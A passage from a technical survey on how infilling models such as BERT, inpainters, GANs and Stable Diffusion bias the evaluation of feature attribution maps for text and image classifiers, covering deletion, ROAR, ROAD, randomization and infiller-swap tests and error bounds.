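Pham and colleagues suspected that this test was biased, because BERT also supplies the words for input marginalization. They repeated it alongside a deletion test, which removes up to 20% of the words without replacing them. They also added the form of leave-one-out that deletes a word, because Kim and colleagues had compared their method only with forms that replace the word with a special token.

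| Dataset and language model | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | deletes them | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, BERT | replaces them | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | deletes them | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | replaces them | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | deletes them | 0.4981 | 0.4416 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | replaces them | 0.4798 | 0.4998 |

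Leave-one-out beats input marginalization whenever the test deletes words and loses to it whenever the test replaces them. We would expect this if each test mainly repeats one method's own measurement. For example, leave-one-out may rank "stepping" highly in "a good stepping stone". If BERT then puts "stepping" back, the classifier's score doesn't change, which counts against leave-one-out.

In the run with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, leave-one-out's plain deletion score also changed, from 0.4241 to 0.4416. That score doesn't use a language model to fill gaps, so the two runs must have differed in more than the infiller, though the order flipped in both.

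The bias works in both directions, so the poor result under plain deletion is not evidence against input marginalization either. Pham and colleagues therefore set both tests aside. They warn that related tests, such as those that keep only the highest-ranked words or add words back in order, have the same bias in principle.

The replacement test measures what is lost when only the context remains, so someone asking the information question might still prefer it. But it can't detect infiller error if it uses the same infiller as the attribution method. Suppose BERT rarely fills in a negative word at a position where real reviews often have one. Input marginalization then scores the original word too low, and the test supports that low ranking because it uses the same skewed replacements.

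### Retraining the classifier

Deleting several words can also lower the score just because the text has become strange. The ROAR test ("remove and retrain") deals with this by deleting the highest-ranked words from every training example and training a new classifier on what is left. If the map found the important words, the new classifier should be less accurate.

Pham and colleagues trained five new classifiers on SST-2 for each setting. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy was 74.59% using leave-one-out rankings and 76.22% using input marginalization rankings, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). The five other comparisons, at 20% and 30% deletion and at all three levels with BERT replacing the words, showed no significant difference, and input marginalization did slightly better in two of them.

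One significant result in six is weak evidence. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, at least one of the six p-values would fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Both methods did find words that matter, since deleting 10% of the words at random left accuracy at 89.22%.

The small advantage of LIME with BERT under retraining is better evidence for infilling. It appeared even when the test deleted words, so it did not depend on LIME and the test both using BERT.

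However, retraining measures how much class information a new classifier can find in the remaining words, and the original classifier may have used different information. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "delightful", and the original classifier responds only to "wonderful". A faithful map ranks "wonderful" first, but after that word is removed, the new classifier can learn from "delightful", so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score.

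### Deletion and localization scores for images

Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion score is more reliable because it blanks pixels rather than using their inpainter. Blanking resembles the grey fill in the plain sliding patch and plain LIME, so any bias of the kind found in text should have favoured those versions, but the inpainted versions still did better.

However, the score also rates random maps well. On ImageNet, a random map got 0.2083, almost as good as the grey sliding patch's 0.1996. On Places365, it did better than the patch, with 0.2151 against 0.2560. Blanking scattered pixels evidently disrupts the classifier whether or not those pixels matter. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also uses random noise as a comparison, and attributes the fall in such tests partly to lost information and partly to how unnatural isolated missing pixels look.

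A map can also get a good deletion score by showing where the object is, even if it doesn't show what this classifier uses. Almost any accurate classifier loses confidence when the object is blanked out, so an infiller that helped outline objects would improve the score for most classifiers.

This problem is more serious for localization error, because the hand-drawn box around the object is the same for every classifier. A program that found objects well without ever running the classifier would get an excellent score.

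An infiller can improve localization scores by hiding evidence the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a ferry a score of 0.90, which falls to 0.30 without the ferry and to 0.50 without the water. With a fill that removes each of them cleanly, the ferry gets an attribution of 0.60 and the water 0.40. A box around every strongly marked area then covers most of the picture, and the test may count it as a miss. An inpainter that uses the visible ferry as context fills the masked water with more water, so the water gets an attribution of zero. The box now fits the ferry, and the localization error falls because the map omits the water, even though the classifier uses it.

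Agarwal and Nguyen's localization results therefore show that inpainting can help an attribution map locate objects, which is useful for some purposes but is little evidence of faithfulness. Their deletion results are better evidence because the deletion test at least runs the classifier.

### When the shape of the gap gives away the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem with retraining image classifiers, called class information leakage. For example, a classifier might decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the test covers it with grey. A new classifier trained on these pictures can get every answer right from which side is grey. Its accuracy stays high, so the test gives the good map a bad score.

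They describe the leak using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after the test has filled the gap. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the class information in the filled picture, which largely determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The test is meant to measure I(C; x′ | M), the class information that comes from pixel values. I(C; M) is the class information in the shape of the mask. The subtracted term is what the mask would add to the class information already in the filled picture. If the gap is plain grey, the picture already shows the mask, so this term is zero and all of I(C; M) counts towards the result. If nobody can tell where the gap was, the last two terms nearly cancel.

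To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and eight attribution methods that don't use infillers. They trained a network on the masks alone. With the masks from one method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full photographs.

They conclude that a test should use "minimally revealing imputation", a fill that reveals as little as possible about the mask. To check a fill, they trained a small network, the imputation predictor, to classify each pixel as original or filled in. The more mistakes it makes, the better the fill hides the mask. It made almost none when the fill was a constant colour.

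The paper's own fill replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. This fill was much harder to detect with the imputation predictor. ROAD, the test the paper recommends, uses this fill without retraining the classifier, so it takes less than 1% of the time ROAR does.

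### A generative model hides the gap but adds content

Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that learns to detect its fills. The GAN hid the mask best, but it added new patterns to a dog's body and produced visible artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. The imputation predictor measures only whether a fill can be detected, so a convincing fill scores well even if its content is invented.

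They judged the fills partly by how consistently two versions of the test ranked the eight attribution methods. One version removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and the other removes the lowest-ranked first. If both measure the quality of an attribution map, their rankings of the methods should be similar. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The Food-101 results come from larger photographs of dishes.

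| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Noisy average of neighbours | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| GAN | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

The noisy average was clearly the most consistent fill on CIFAR-10. On Food-101, the recommended version without retraining had a correlation of −0.03, compared with 0.32 for the constant colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' accuracy curves lie close together on Food-101, so small differences can change the ranking. Even so, the evidence that ROAD ranks methods consistently comes mostly from CIFAR-10. The GAN hid the gaps best but did worst without retraining on both datasets.

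Consistency is also an imperfect goal, because two tests can disagree without either being at fault. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a map that marks pixels scattered over a photograph of a ship. The pixels are redundant, since the marked ones and the unmarked ones are each enough to recognise the ship. The map therefore does well on the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels and badly on the one that removes the highest-ranked.

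The choice of fill can nearly erase the difference between two attribution methods' scores. Rong and colleagues ranked the pixels of each CIFAR-10 photograph using smoothed versions of two standard methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They then removed the highest-ranked half and ran the original classifier on the result, with lower accuracy counting as a better score for the method.

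| Fill | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 14.7% | 48.5% |
| Noisy average of neighbours | 45.6% | 64.8% |
| GAN | 66.6% | 69.6% |

With a constant colour, Integrated Gradients seems better by 34 points, but with the GAN the gap is only three points. The GAN may have rebuilt the photographs so well that it no longer mattered which half was missing. Alternatively, the large gap with a constant colour may arise mostly because one method's masks disrupt the classifier more. The accuracy figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

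Qin and colleagues argue that a perfect inpainter would hide the mask completely but add class information through its fill. Strictly speaking, the fill can't reveal more about a particular photograph's class than the kept pixels and the mask already do, but it can put that information in a form the classifier recognises, as when an inpainter completes a bird from its beak.

Qin and colleagues' own test has a similar weakness. It trains one generator to rebuild the picture from the selected features and another to rebuild it from the rest, then runs the original classifier on both. A good method should give high accuracy with the selected features and low accuracy without them. However, training partly rewards each generator when the classifier returns the expected label, so a generator can increase its reward by adding evidence for a class. Before running the generator, Qin and colleagues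 fill the gaps with random values from the training data, which makes the mask harder for the generator to detect but doesn't remove this incentive.

One of their experiments shows how misleading a retrained model's accuracy can be. They altered a short stretch in half of their recordings of mouse movements and trained a classifier to detect the alteration, so they knew where the evidence was. VIBI, an attribution method that trains a new predictor on the features it selects, reached 97% accuracy with that predictor, even though none of the selected features were in the altered stretch. VIBI had apparently encoded the answer in its choice of features.

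### Painting the runner-up class

Filling the gaps in such tests is not new. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) already used a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf use Stable Diffusion and tell it what to draw. Their test checks whether repainting the highest-ranked region can change the classifier's answer to its second choice, the runner-up class:

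1. For each class, Stable Diffusion generates 20 pictures from the class name. The class stays in the test if the classifier recognises at least half of them.
2. The program selects photographs whose runner-up class passed this check.
3. The attribution method under test produces a map, which the program reduces to patches of 16 by 16 pixels because Stable Diffusion copes badly with scattered single pixels.
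4. The program masks the highest-ranked 10% of the picture, then larger shares up to 50%.
5. Stable Diffusion fills each gap, with the name of the runner-up class as its prompt.
6. If the classifier now ranks the runner-up first, the map earns up to one point. Otherwise it earns nothing.

Requiring a particular new class improves on many older tests. When Cohen and colleagues blanked or blurred pixels, the classifier sometimes changed its answer to an unrelated class, such as a jigsaw puzzle, and the older tests counted this as a success for the map.

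But the result also depends on what Stable Diffusion can generate. Only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes passed the check for two of the classifiers, and 704 passed for a third. The excluded classes often involve fine distinctions, so the test provides little evidence about how well a map explains those distinctions.

Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because with larger masks Stable Diffusion often adds another object of the runner-up class. A smaller mask doesn't rule this out. If a photograph shows a dog in front of a large empty lawn and the runner-up is "cat", Stable Diffusion could paint a cat on the lawn. The classifier's answer might then change to "cat" even if the classifier had never used the lawn.

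Stable Diffusion also works better when it has a large connected area to fill, so the new test may favour maps that mark one compact area. SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered, ranked first for convolutional networks in older tests, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad scored higher in the new one. Cohen and colleagues think SmoothGrad did well in the older tests because scattered blank pixels confuse the classifier. That is plausible, but scattered gaps are also difficult for Stable Diffusion to fill, so the new ranking may partly reflect the infiller's limits.

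The final score has a further complication. After a successful change, the program makes a new map for the runner-up class with the same attribution method. The map earns the share of its highest-ranked pixels that lie in the repainted area or were already highly ranked for that class. A method that returned the same map for every picture and class would always earn the full point. Random maps drawn afresh each time would earn an average of only 0.19 points for a successful change with a 10% mask, since

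$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.19$$

The weighting therefore rewards a method for agreeing with itself. This may partly explain why the test separates real methods from random maps so well, which Cohen and colleagues present as its main advantage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average separation was 0.55 for the VGG network, compared with 0.42 for the best older test. On a vision transformer, the new test did about as well as blur. Without the weighting, the attribution methods' scores were closer together.

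### Agreement with human preference

Cohen and colleagues also compared their test with human judgement. For each older test, they chose ten pictures for which the old and new tests ranked different maps first. Participants saw the picture, the classifier's answer and both maps, and chose the map that fitted better. Across 656 responses, the 22 participants overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new test had ranked first, and they agreed closely with one another.

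Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign of both faithfulness and plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people). It is good evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness, because the participants did not know what the classifier had used and could only judge whether a map marked the part of the picture they expected to matter. If a classifier recognised ferries by the water, most people would probably still prefer a map that wrongly marked the ferry.

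Stable Diffusion and the participants have also both learned what objects look like, so the test and the participants could rate the same map highly whatever the classifier relied on. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if some of the classifiers were known to rely on shortcuts and the test still gave higher scores to the maps that revealed those shortcuts.

None of the attribution methods in the study used an infiller, so Stable Diffusion gave none of them the advantage that BERT gave input marginalization. Using the same test to compare LIME with and without Stable Diffusion would give that advantage to the version that uses it.

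Some classifiers cannot be tested fairly with inpainting. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) examines attribution maps for detectors of AI-generated images. Its tests could not use a diffusion model to fill removed regions, because the fill would add the traces of generation that the detectors look for.

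## Tests that show which model an attribution reflects

To test whether the classifier or the infiller produced a particular attribution, researchers can change one of the two models, keep everything else the same, and see whether the attribution changes. This is more direct than scoring the whole attribution map, which can't show which model produced a particular attribution.

### Randomizing the classifier

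The classifier randomization test keeps the input, the mask and the infiller fixed and replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers. An attribution that depended on what the classifier had learned should then change. If it stays the same, it must come from something else, such as the infiller or the input. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions of the test that randomize all the weights at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from either end of the network. Sarpong and Commey also describe a version that trains the classifier on shuffled labels.

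Pham and colleagues used a mild version of the test, randomizing only the last layer of their text classifiers and leaving the other layers with their trained weights.

| Change after randomization | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words whose attribution changed sign | 62.27% | 71.41% |
| SST-2, average change in attribution | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| e-SNLI, words whose attribution changed sign | 49.57% | 56.07% |
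| e-SNLI, average change in attribution | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The changes in attribution size were about 1.5 times larger for leave-one-out than for input marginalization on SST-2, and 1.6 times larger on e-SNLI. Some of the gap on SST-2 may arise because input marginalization's initial attributions were smaller. On e-SNLI the two methods started with the same average size, so this does not explain the gap there.

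The sign changes are harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues treat more of them as better, but two unrelated maps would differ in sign about half the time if positive and negative attributions were equally common. Both methods were close to or above that level. Restoration can't explain the difference in signs, because the factor 1 − q shrinks an attribution but never reverses its sign.

The clearest evidence comes from individual words. In the e-SNLI sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", the attributions of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomizations. BERT gives these words probabilities of 0.9997, 0.9877 and 0.9628, so their attributions, measured in probability, can't exceed about 0.0003, 0.012 and 0.037 for any classifier. The limit in log-odds is looser, but this matters little here because a classifier is unlikely to be almost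 certain after its last layer is randomized.

If an attribution stays low after randomization, a high q therefore suggests that the infiller caused it. If q is low, the word may be one that neither classifier responds to, as with many commas.

High attributions can also survive when the model is randomized, especially in images. A random network may respond to any large change in the pixels, so its map can mark the regions that the infiller guesses badly. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, uses a test that would help to detect this. It randomizes the model with five different seeds and compares the trained model's map with the random models' maps, the random models' maps with one another, and both kinds of map with the input. If the random models' maps resemble one another, they share a cause other than the model's training.

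A useful fourth test compares the attribution map with a map of how far the infiller's fills differ from the original image. *Analyzing Atypical Local Features in Museum Artifacts using Generative Image Inpainting* (2026) makes such difference maps to find unusual parts of museum objects. It repaints each part with a diffusion model and measures the perceptual distance from the original, without using a classifier. If an attribution map closely matches the difference map, much of its pattern could come from the infiller.

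The result also depends on how the researcher compares two maps, so it is safer to report several measures. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map whose cosine similarity with its randomized version was 0.963, which suggests failure, but only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches were the same, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, a map that gives two regions 1.2 and 0.8 has a cosine of 0.92 with one that gives them 0.8 and 1.2, although the order is reversed. *GNN-VIEW* avoids rank correlation because the many values near zero in its maps would inflate the result, and infilled maps can also contain many such values.

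A map can pass the test and still be distorted by the infiller. In the kitchen example, a random classifier responds differently to the invented cat, so the map changes and passes, even though the fruit bowl's original attribution reflected the cat. A map that hides a shared shortcut can also pass. If the infiller keeps restoring the grass under a cow, the grass's attribution stays near zero after randomization, but the cow's may disappear, which changes the map as a whole a lot. Sarpong and Commey therefore call such checks necessary but not sufficient.

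### A generator trained without the classifier

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) ran the randomization test on two versions of a GAN, one trained with the classifier and one without it. The method explains why an image belongs to one class rather than another. To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, the GAN generates a 6 that looks as similar as possible to the original 0. An attribution method then compares the two images.

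Such a GAN normally learns with its own class discriminator, a network that predicts which class a generated image shows. Shih and colleagues replaced this discriminator with the classifier they wanted to explain. For comparison, they trained a similar GAN with its own class discriminator, without using the classifier.

The two GANs generated similar images for the trained classifier. The researchers then randomized the classifier layer by layer, starting at the output. The generated images and attribution maps changed with GANMEX but stayed almost the same with the stand-alone GAN. The paper shows this in pictures of digits and gives no measure of similarity.

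The stand-alone GAN's images had to stay the same, since nothing in its training involved the classifier. It is more informative that the maps stayed the same too. Integrated Gradients, one of the attribution methods in the study, shows how this can happen. It gives pixel i the attribution

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

where x is the original image, x′ is the generated one and S is the class score. The integral averages the classifier's sensitivity to the pixel along a straight path between the two images. The difference in front of it depends only on the GAN. Wherever the GAN leaves a pixel unchanged, the attribution is zero for every classifier, so the map can keep the outline of the GAN's edit even when the classifier is random. The factor 1 − q has the same effect on predictable words.

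GANMEX's better result comes partly from its design. Its images can change only if the GAN is retrained with the randomized classifier, and new images change the maps whether or not the maps are accurate. Training a generator against the classifier also adds a source of error. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's expectations or artefacts of the optimization.

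Shih and colleagues argue that FIDO's maps, too, reflect its pre-trained inpainter more than the classifier. Their ablation supports the general concern but doesn't test this claim about FIDO, because it used whole generated digits rather than fills, and FIDO uses the classifier throughout its search for a mask. Testing the claim would require repeating that search with a randomized classifier.

### Swapping infillers

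The opposite test keeps the classifier, the image and the mask fixed and changes the infiller. Both attributions start from the same f(x), so any difference larger than random variation must come from the fills. The test doesn't show which infiller is more accurate, and two infillers that produce similar attributions may share an error if they were trained on similar photographs.

In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) swapped infillers on artificial motion data. They generated the data themselves, so they could calculate the correct Shapley values for each trained classifier. The table gives the error for attributions to time windows, which is one minus the correlation with the correct values, so lower is better.

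| Infiller | Five loosely linked joints | Skeleton of 17 linked joints |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Flow-matching model | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian formula | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Exact distribution, five random draws | 0.21 | 0.20 |

On the same classifiers, one of the two learned infillers produced more than twice as much error as the other. A reader who saw only the flow-matching map could easily think the classifier caused a pattern that came from the infiller.

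Even a perfect infiller leaves some error, shown in the last row, because five draws give only a rough average. Without a comparison like this, a swap test can't distinguish random variation from a difference between infillers.

The autoencoder even scored better than the exact distribution, probably because the correct answers here come from running the classifier once on the average fill, while the general attribution formula averages the classifier's scores over many fills. An infiller whose draws stay close to the average scores well by this standard even if it leaves out rare content.

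*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* has the largest inpainter swap involving a diffusion model. It repeated its evaluation of 19 vision-language models on 1,306 scenes edited with MAT, a GAN-based inpainter. With the original diffusion inpainter, the models picked the object that mattered most to people in 57% to 65% of scenes, compared with 73% agreement between groups of people. The gap between models and people remained significant with MAT.

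As another check, the study swapped the program that compares descriptions, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores of single objects was between 0.93 and 0.98 for every model. Computing the same correlation between scores from two inpainters would be a good way to show how far each object's importance depends on the infiller.

### Varying the random seed

A diffusion model starts from random noise, which the seed determines. Wang and colleagues list this noise among the sources of unwanted objects. Changing only the seed shows how much an attribution depends on a single fill.

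In the desk example, where three fills in four show a keyboard and the rest show a plate of food, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.26. The error of an average over n fills is about 0.26/√n, which is 0.12 for five fills and 0.03 for a hundred. With five fills, there is a 24% chance (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24) that none shows a plate, in which case the attribution would wrongly look certain because all five agree.

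The museum study used five fills for each part and averaged the distances. That seems reasonable for ranking unusual features, but five could be too few for an attribution that depends on rare content.

Variation between seeds is not always a fault, since real desks may hold either object. The test also misses any mistake the infiller makes with every seed. Swapping infillers is more likely to expose such mistakes.

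### Recording and checking every fill

An attribution is easier to interpret if the researcher saves every fill with its seed, prompt and classifier score, and notes what it contains. The attribution then splits into contributions from each kind of content k:

$$a_G(r) = \sum_k \pi_k \left( f(x) - \bar{f}_k \right)$$

π_k is the share of fills with that content, and the barred term is their average score. A large share of restored objects, or a large contribution from one invented object, suggests that the attribution reflects the infiller. For text, BERT's list of candidate words and their probabilities provides most of this record.

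The record should also cover changes outside the mask. In *Revealing the Gap*, removing a television with a pink light also removed the light's glow from the wall. The study measured such changes in every edited scene, and they correlated only weakly with the size of the removed object (−0.166). They affected people and nearly all the models to a similar degree, so they can't explain why the models relied more on size than people did.

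Someone then has to identify what each fill contains, and the classifier being tested is poorly suited to this. For example, when a class fails the initial recognition check in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Stable Diffusion may be unable to generate it, or the classifier may be unable to recognise it. A second classifier trained on other data would help separate these causes, although it may share some of the first one's weaknesses. It should be given the fill without the surrounding picture, because half a car visible outside the fill can be enough to produce the label "car".

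People can judge the content directly. *Revealing the Gap* had 14 annotators, two for each image, compare the original with the edited version. The researchers reviewed every image that either annotator had marked as a failure and discarded those where the object remained. But the annotators answered only whether the object was gone, so a fill that replaced a chair with a dog would have passed. A second question about what had replaced the object would have covered this.

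Aghakishiyeva and colleagues had experts judge whether each edited scene was ecologically plausible. For the eight failed removals, it would also help to mark whether each remaining detection lay inside the mask.

People can miss faint textures that a classifier responds to, though ROAD's imputation predictor may find some of these traces.

### Planting a known shortcut

These tests are easier to interpret when the right answer is known, which a researcher can arrange by planting evidence in the training data. Suppose every truck in the training photographs has a blue dot in one corner, and the trained classifier's "truck" score falls from 0.95 to 0.40 when someone erases the dot. An infiller that never draws blue dots gives the corner an attribution of 0.55. An infiller trained on the same photographs might redraw the dot nine times in ten, which would reduce the average attribution to 0.055.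 The classifier is the same in both cases, so the lower attribution is due to the infiller and understates how much the classifier relies on the dot.

A classifier may ignore planted evidence, so it is important to first erase the dot and check the score. Shih and colleagues used BAM, a set of images made by pasting objects onto background scenes, and treated each combination of object and scene as a class. Attribution should fall on the object when two classes share a scene, and on the scene when they share an object. They divided the average attribution per pixel in the shared area by the average in the area that differed, so a lower ratio is better.

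| What differs between the classes | Black image | Nearest training image | GANMEX image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.459 |
| Scene | 2.440 | 1.254 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both rows, but its score of 1.027 means the shared object still got slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene that distinguished the classes. Either the map or the classifier could be responsible, because the pasted images show where the useful evidence was but not which part of it the classifier used.

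*MotionBench-XAI* avoids this problem by calculating the correct values from each trained classifier. It also shows that the right answer depends on the question. Papillon and colleagues tested a method that replaced missing values with zero, which happened to be the average in this data. Its map had an error of 0.00 against the correct answer for replacement that ignores the other inputs, but 0.25 against the correct answer for replacement that takes them into account. In the truck example, 0.055 would likewise be a fair answer to the information question if trucks in the data nearly always have dots.

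An arbitrary mark is also an easy case, because an inpainter trained on ordinary photographs will rarely redraw something like a blue dot. A map that finds the dot is therefore little evidence that it would reveal a shortcut such as water around ships. A harder and more useful test would be to plant a natural feature that the infiller tends to restore.

### An order for testing one image

The tests that need the least computation should come first, and most of them can reuse the same fills. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives a photograph of a tram a score of 0.92, and we want to know whether it relies on the overhead wires.

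1. **Generate and record the fills.** The researcher masks the wires and fills the gap with 20 different seeds. The average score is 0.78, so the wires get an attribution of 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05.

2. **Check what the fills contain.** Two people who don't know the scores sort the fills. The infiller has redrawn the wires in 15 of them, which score 0.90 on average. Four show empty sky and score 0.50, and one shows a crane and scores 0.10. The contributions are 0.015 from the wires, 0.084 from the sky and 0.041 from the crane. The single crane therefore accounts for almost a third of the attribution.

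3. **Randomize the classifier.** The researcher repeats the first step for 40 regions of the photograph, then runs the saved fills through five classifiers with random weights. The five random maps have an average rank correlation of 0.7 with one another but only 0.1 with the trained classifier's map. The random maps probably share a pattern from the fills, which the trained map mostly doesn't follow. The wires could still have too low an attribution, because most of their fills restored them.

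4. **Swap the infiller.** An inpainter built for object removal fills the same gap 20 times. It paints empty sky in 19 fills, which again score 0.50, and redraws the wires in one, which scores 0.90. The average is 0.52 and the attribution rises to 0.40. The classifier gave the same scores to the same kinds of content, so the two infillers disagree only about how often each kind appears.

5. **Plant a shortcut if the decision is important.** The researcher trains a copy of the classifier on photographs in which only trams have overhead wires, and confirms that its score falls when someone edits the wires out by hand. If the first infiller still gives the wires almost no attribution, its maps can't rule out this shortcut in the original classifier.

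After the fourth step, the researcher has a partial answer. Replacing the wires with empty sky lowers the score by 0.42, so the classifier responds to the wires, unless it is reacting to a flaw in the painted sky. The researcher could check for that with a few hand-edited photographs. Answering the information question requires knowing how often real photographs with the same visible tram and street have wires in the gap. If they nearly always do, the first infiller's low attribution is closer to the right answer than the second one's 0.40.

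## Whether the two models' errors can be separated

The tests on the tram photograph did not establish how often real photographs with the same visible street have wires in the gap. Infiller error depends on that frequency.

### How far a wrong fill can shift an attribution

Suppose the gap can hold any of several contents z. Write p(z) for the true probability of each content given the kept part, G(z) for the infiller's probability, and f(z) for the classifier's score on the completed input. Infiller error is then

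$$a_G - a_p = -\sum_z \big(G(z) - p(z)\big)\, f(z)$$

In the desk example, the infiller's probability is 0.25 too high for keyboards, which score 0.80, and 0.25 too low for plates of food, which score 0.20. The error is therefore −(0.25 × 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.20) = −0.15, as before.

Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so whatever the infiller paints too often must be balanced by what it paints too rarely. The size of this imbalance is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

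$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z |G(z) - p(z)|$$

The error is largest when the classifier gives its highest score to everything the infiller overproduces and its lowest score to everything it underproduces. Since scores lie between 0 and 1,

$$|a_G - a_p| \le D\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min}) \le D$$

For the desk, D is 0.25 and the scores differ by 0.60, and multiplying these gives exactly 0.15. If the two scores were equal, the infiller's mistake would cause no error. The bound applies to attributions measured in probability, not in log-odds.

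D alone is of little use for images. A detector tested on equal numbers of real and generated fills can be right at most (1 + D)/2 of the time. If some detector is right 95% of the time, D is at least 0.90, and the bound allows an error almost as large as the whole scale. The actual error could still be tiny, because the classifier may not respond to the faint traces that the detector uses.

### The same attribution from different causes

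Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90 and a masked object gets an attribution of 0.40. The infiller may have restored the object in half of its fills, with scores of 0.90 when the object is there and 0.10 when it is not. The average is then 0.50, which is 0.40 below the original score. But the attribution would also be 0.40 if the infiller always removed the object and the classifier still gave the background 0.50.

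The classifier relies on the object twice as much in the restoration case, where losing the object lowers the output by 0.80 instead of 0.40, but the map shows the same number for both cases. Attributions for other regions don't help, because each has the same ambiguity.

A researcher who saves the fills can tell restoration from clean removal, because the scores split between 0.90 and 0.10 with restoration and are all 0.50 with clean removal. More generally, a researcher can run both models as often as necessary to measure what the infiller generates and how the classifier scores it. This may be enough for someone asking the intervention question about removing the object.

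The information question also requires the true conditional distribution, which neither model contains. The correct attribution depends on how often real photographs with the same surroundings have the object in the gap:

| Real photographs with the object in the gap | Correct attribution if the score without the object is 0.10 | Correct attribution if the score without the object is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
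| 10% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

An attribution of 0.40 could therefore be far too high or far too low, even after someone has inspected every fill.

Each photograph shows only one real way to fill its gap, and collecting more photographs doesn't directly solve this, because no two have the same pixels around the gap. Frye and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of drug use, where each person had only ten yes-or-no features. Many people matched on the kept features, so they could draw the missing values from real people who matched.

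*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, takes a similar approach to categorical data, counting how often each combination occurs. For continuous data, one of its methods gives more weight to training examples that resemble the kept part. This assumes that similar surroundings have similar completions. With photographs, someone would have to define what makes two streets similar, and an inpainter in effect learns such a definition during training.

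### Ranking infillers on held-out data

One real completion per photograph is still enough to compare infillers on average. Let k be the kept part of an image, v(k) the average score over the infiller's fills, and μ(k) the average score over real completions. The attribution is f(x) − v(k), and the infiller error is μ(k) − v(k). For a given k,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - v)^2 \mid k\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - \mu)^2 \mid k\big] + (\mu - v)^2$$

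This follows from writing f(x) − v as (f(x) − μ) + (μ − v), squaring it, and averaging. The cross term averages to zero because μ is the average of f(x) over real completions and v does not change with the content of the gap. The first term on the right is irreducible because it comes from differences between real completions that nobody could predict from k. The second is the squared infiller error.

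A researcher can estimate the left side by masking parts of held-out images, filling them in, and comparing the classifier's average score on the filled images with its score on the original. The irreducible term is the same for every infiller, so the infiller with the smallest average squared difference also has the smallest average squared error. Frye and colleagues use this measure to evaluate their generative model. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* uses the same property to train regression models that predict the conditional average directly.

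Suppose 80% of real photographs with certain surroundings have the object in the gap, and the scores are again 0.90 with it and 0.10 without it. The correct average is 0.74.

| Infiller restores the object in | Average squared gap | Irreducible part | Squared infiller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of fills | 0.109 | 0.102 | 0.006 |
| 50% of fills | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.058 |
| No fills | 0.512 | 0.102 | 0.410 |

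The researcher sees only the average squared gaps, but these rank the infillers correctly. The ranking can reverse on a single photograph. The object would be absent from one photograph in five, and there the squared gap would be 0.314 for the infiller that restores it 70% of the time and 0.160 for the one that restores it half the time.

The gap between f(x) and v is the attribution, so the infiller with the smallest squared attributions scores best on this measure. The measure is appropriate for the information question but not for choosing an object remover. The object remover comes last in the table because it never restores the object.

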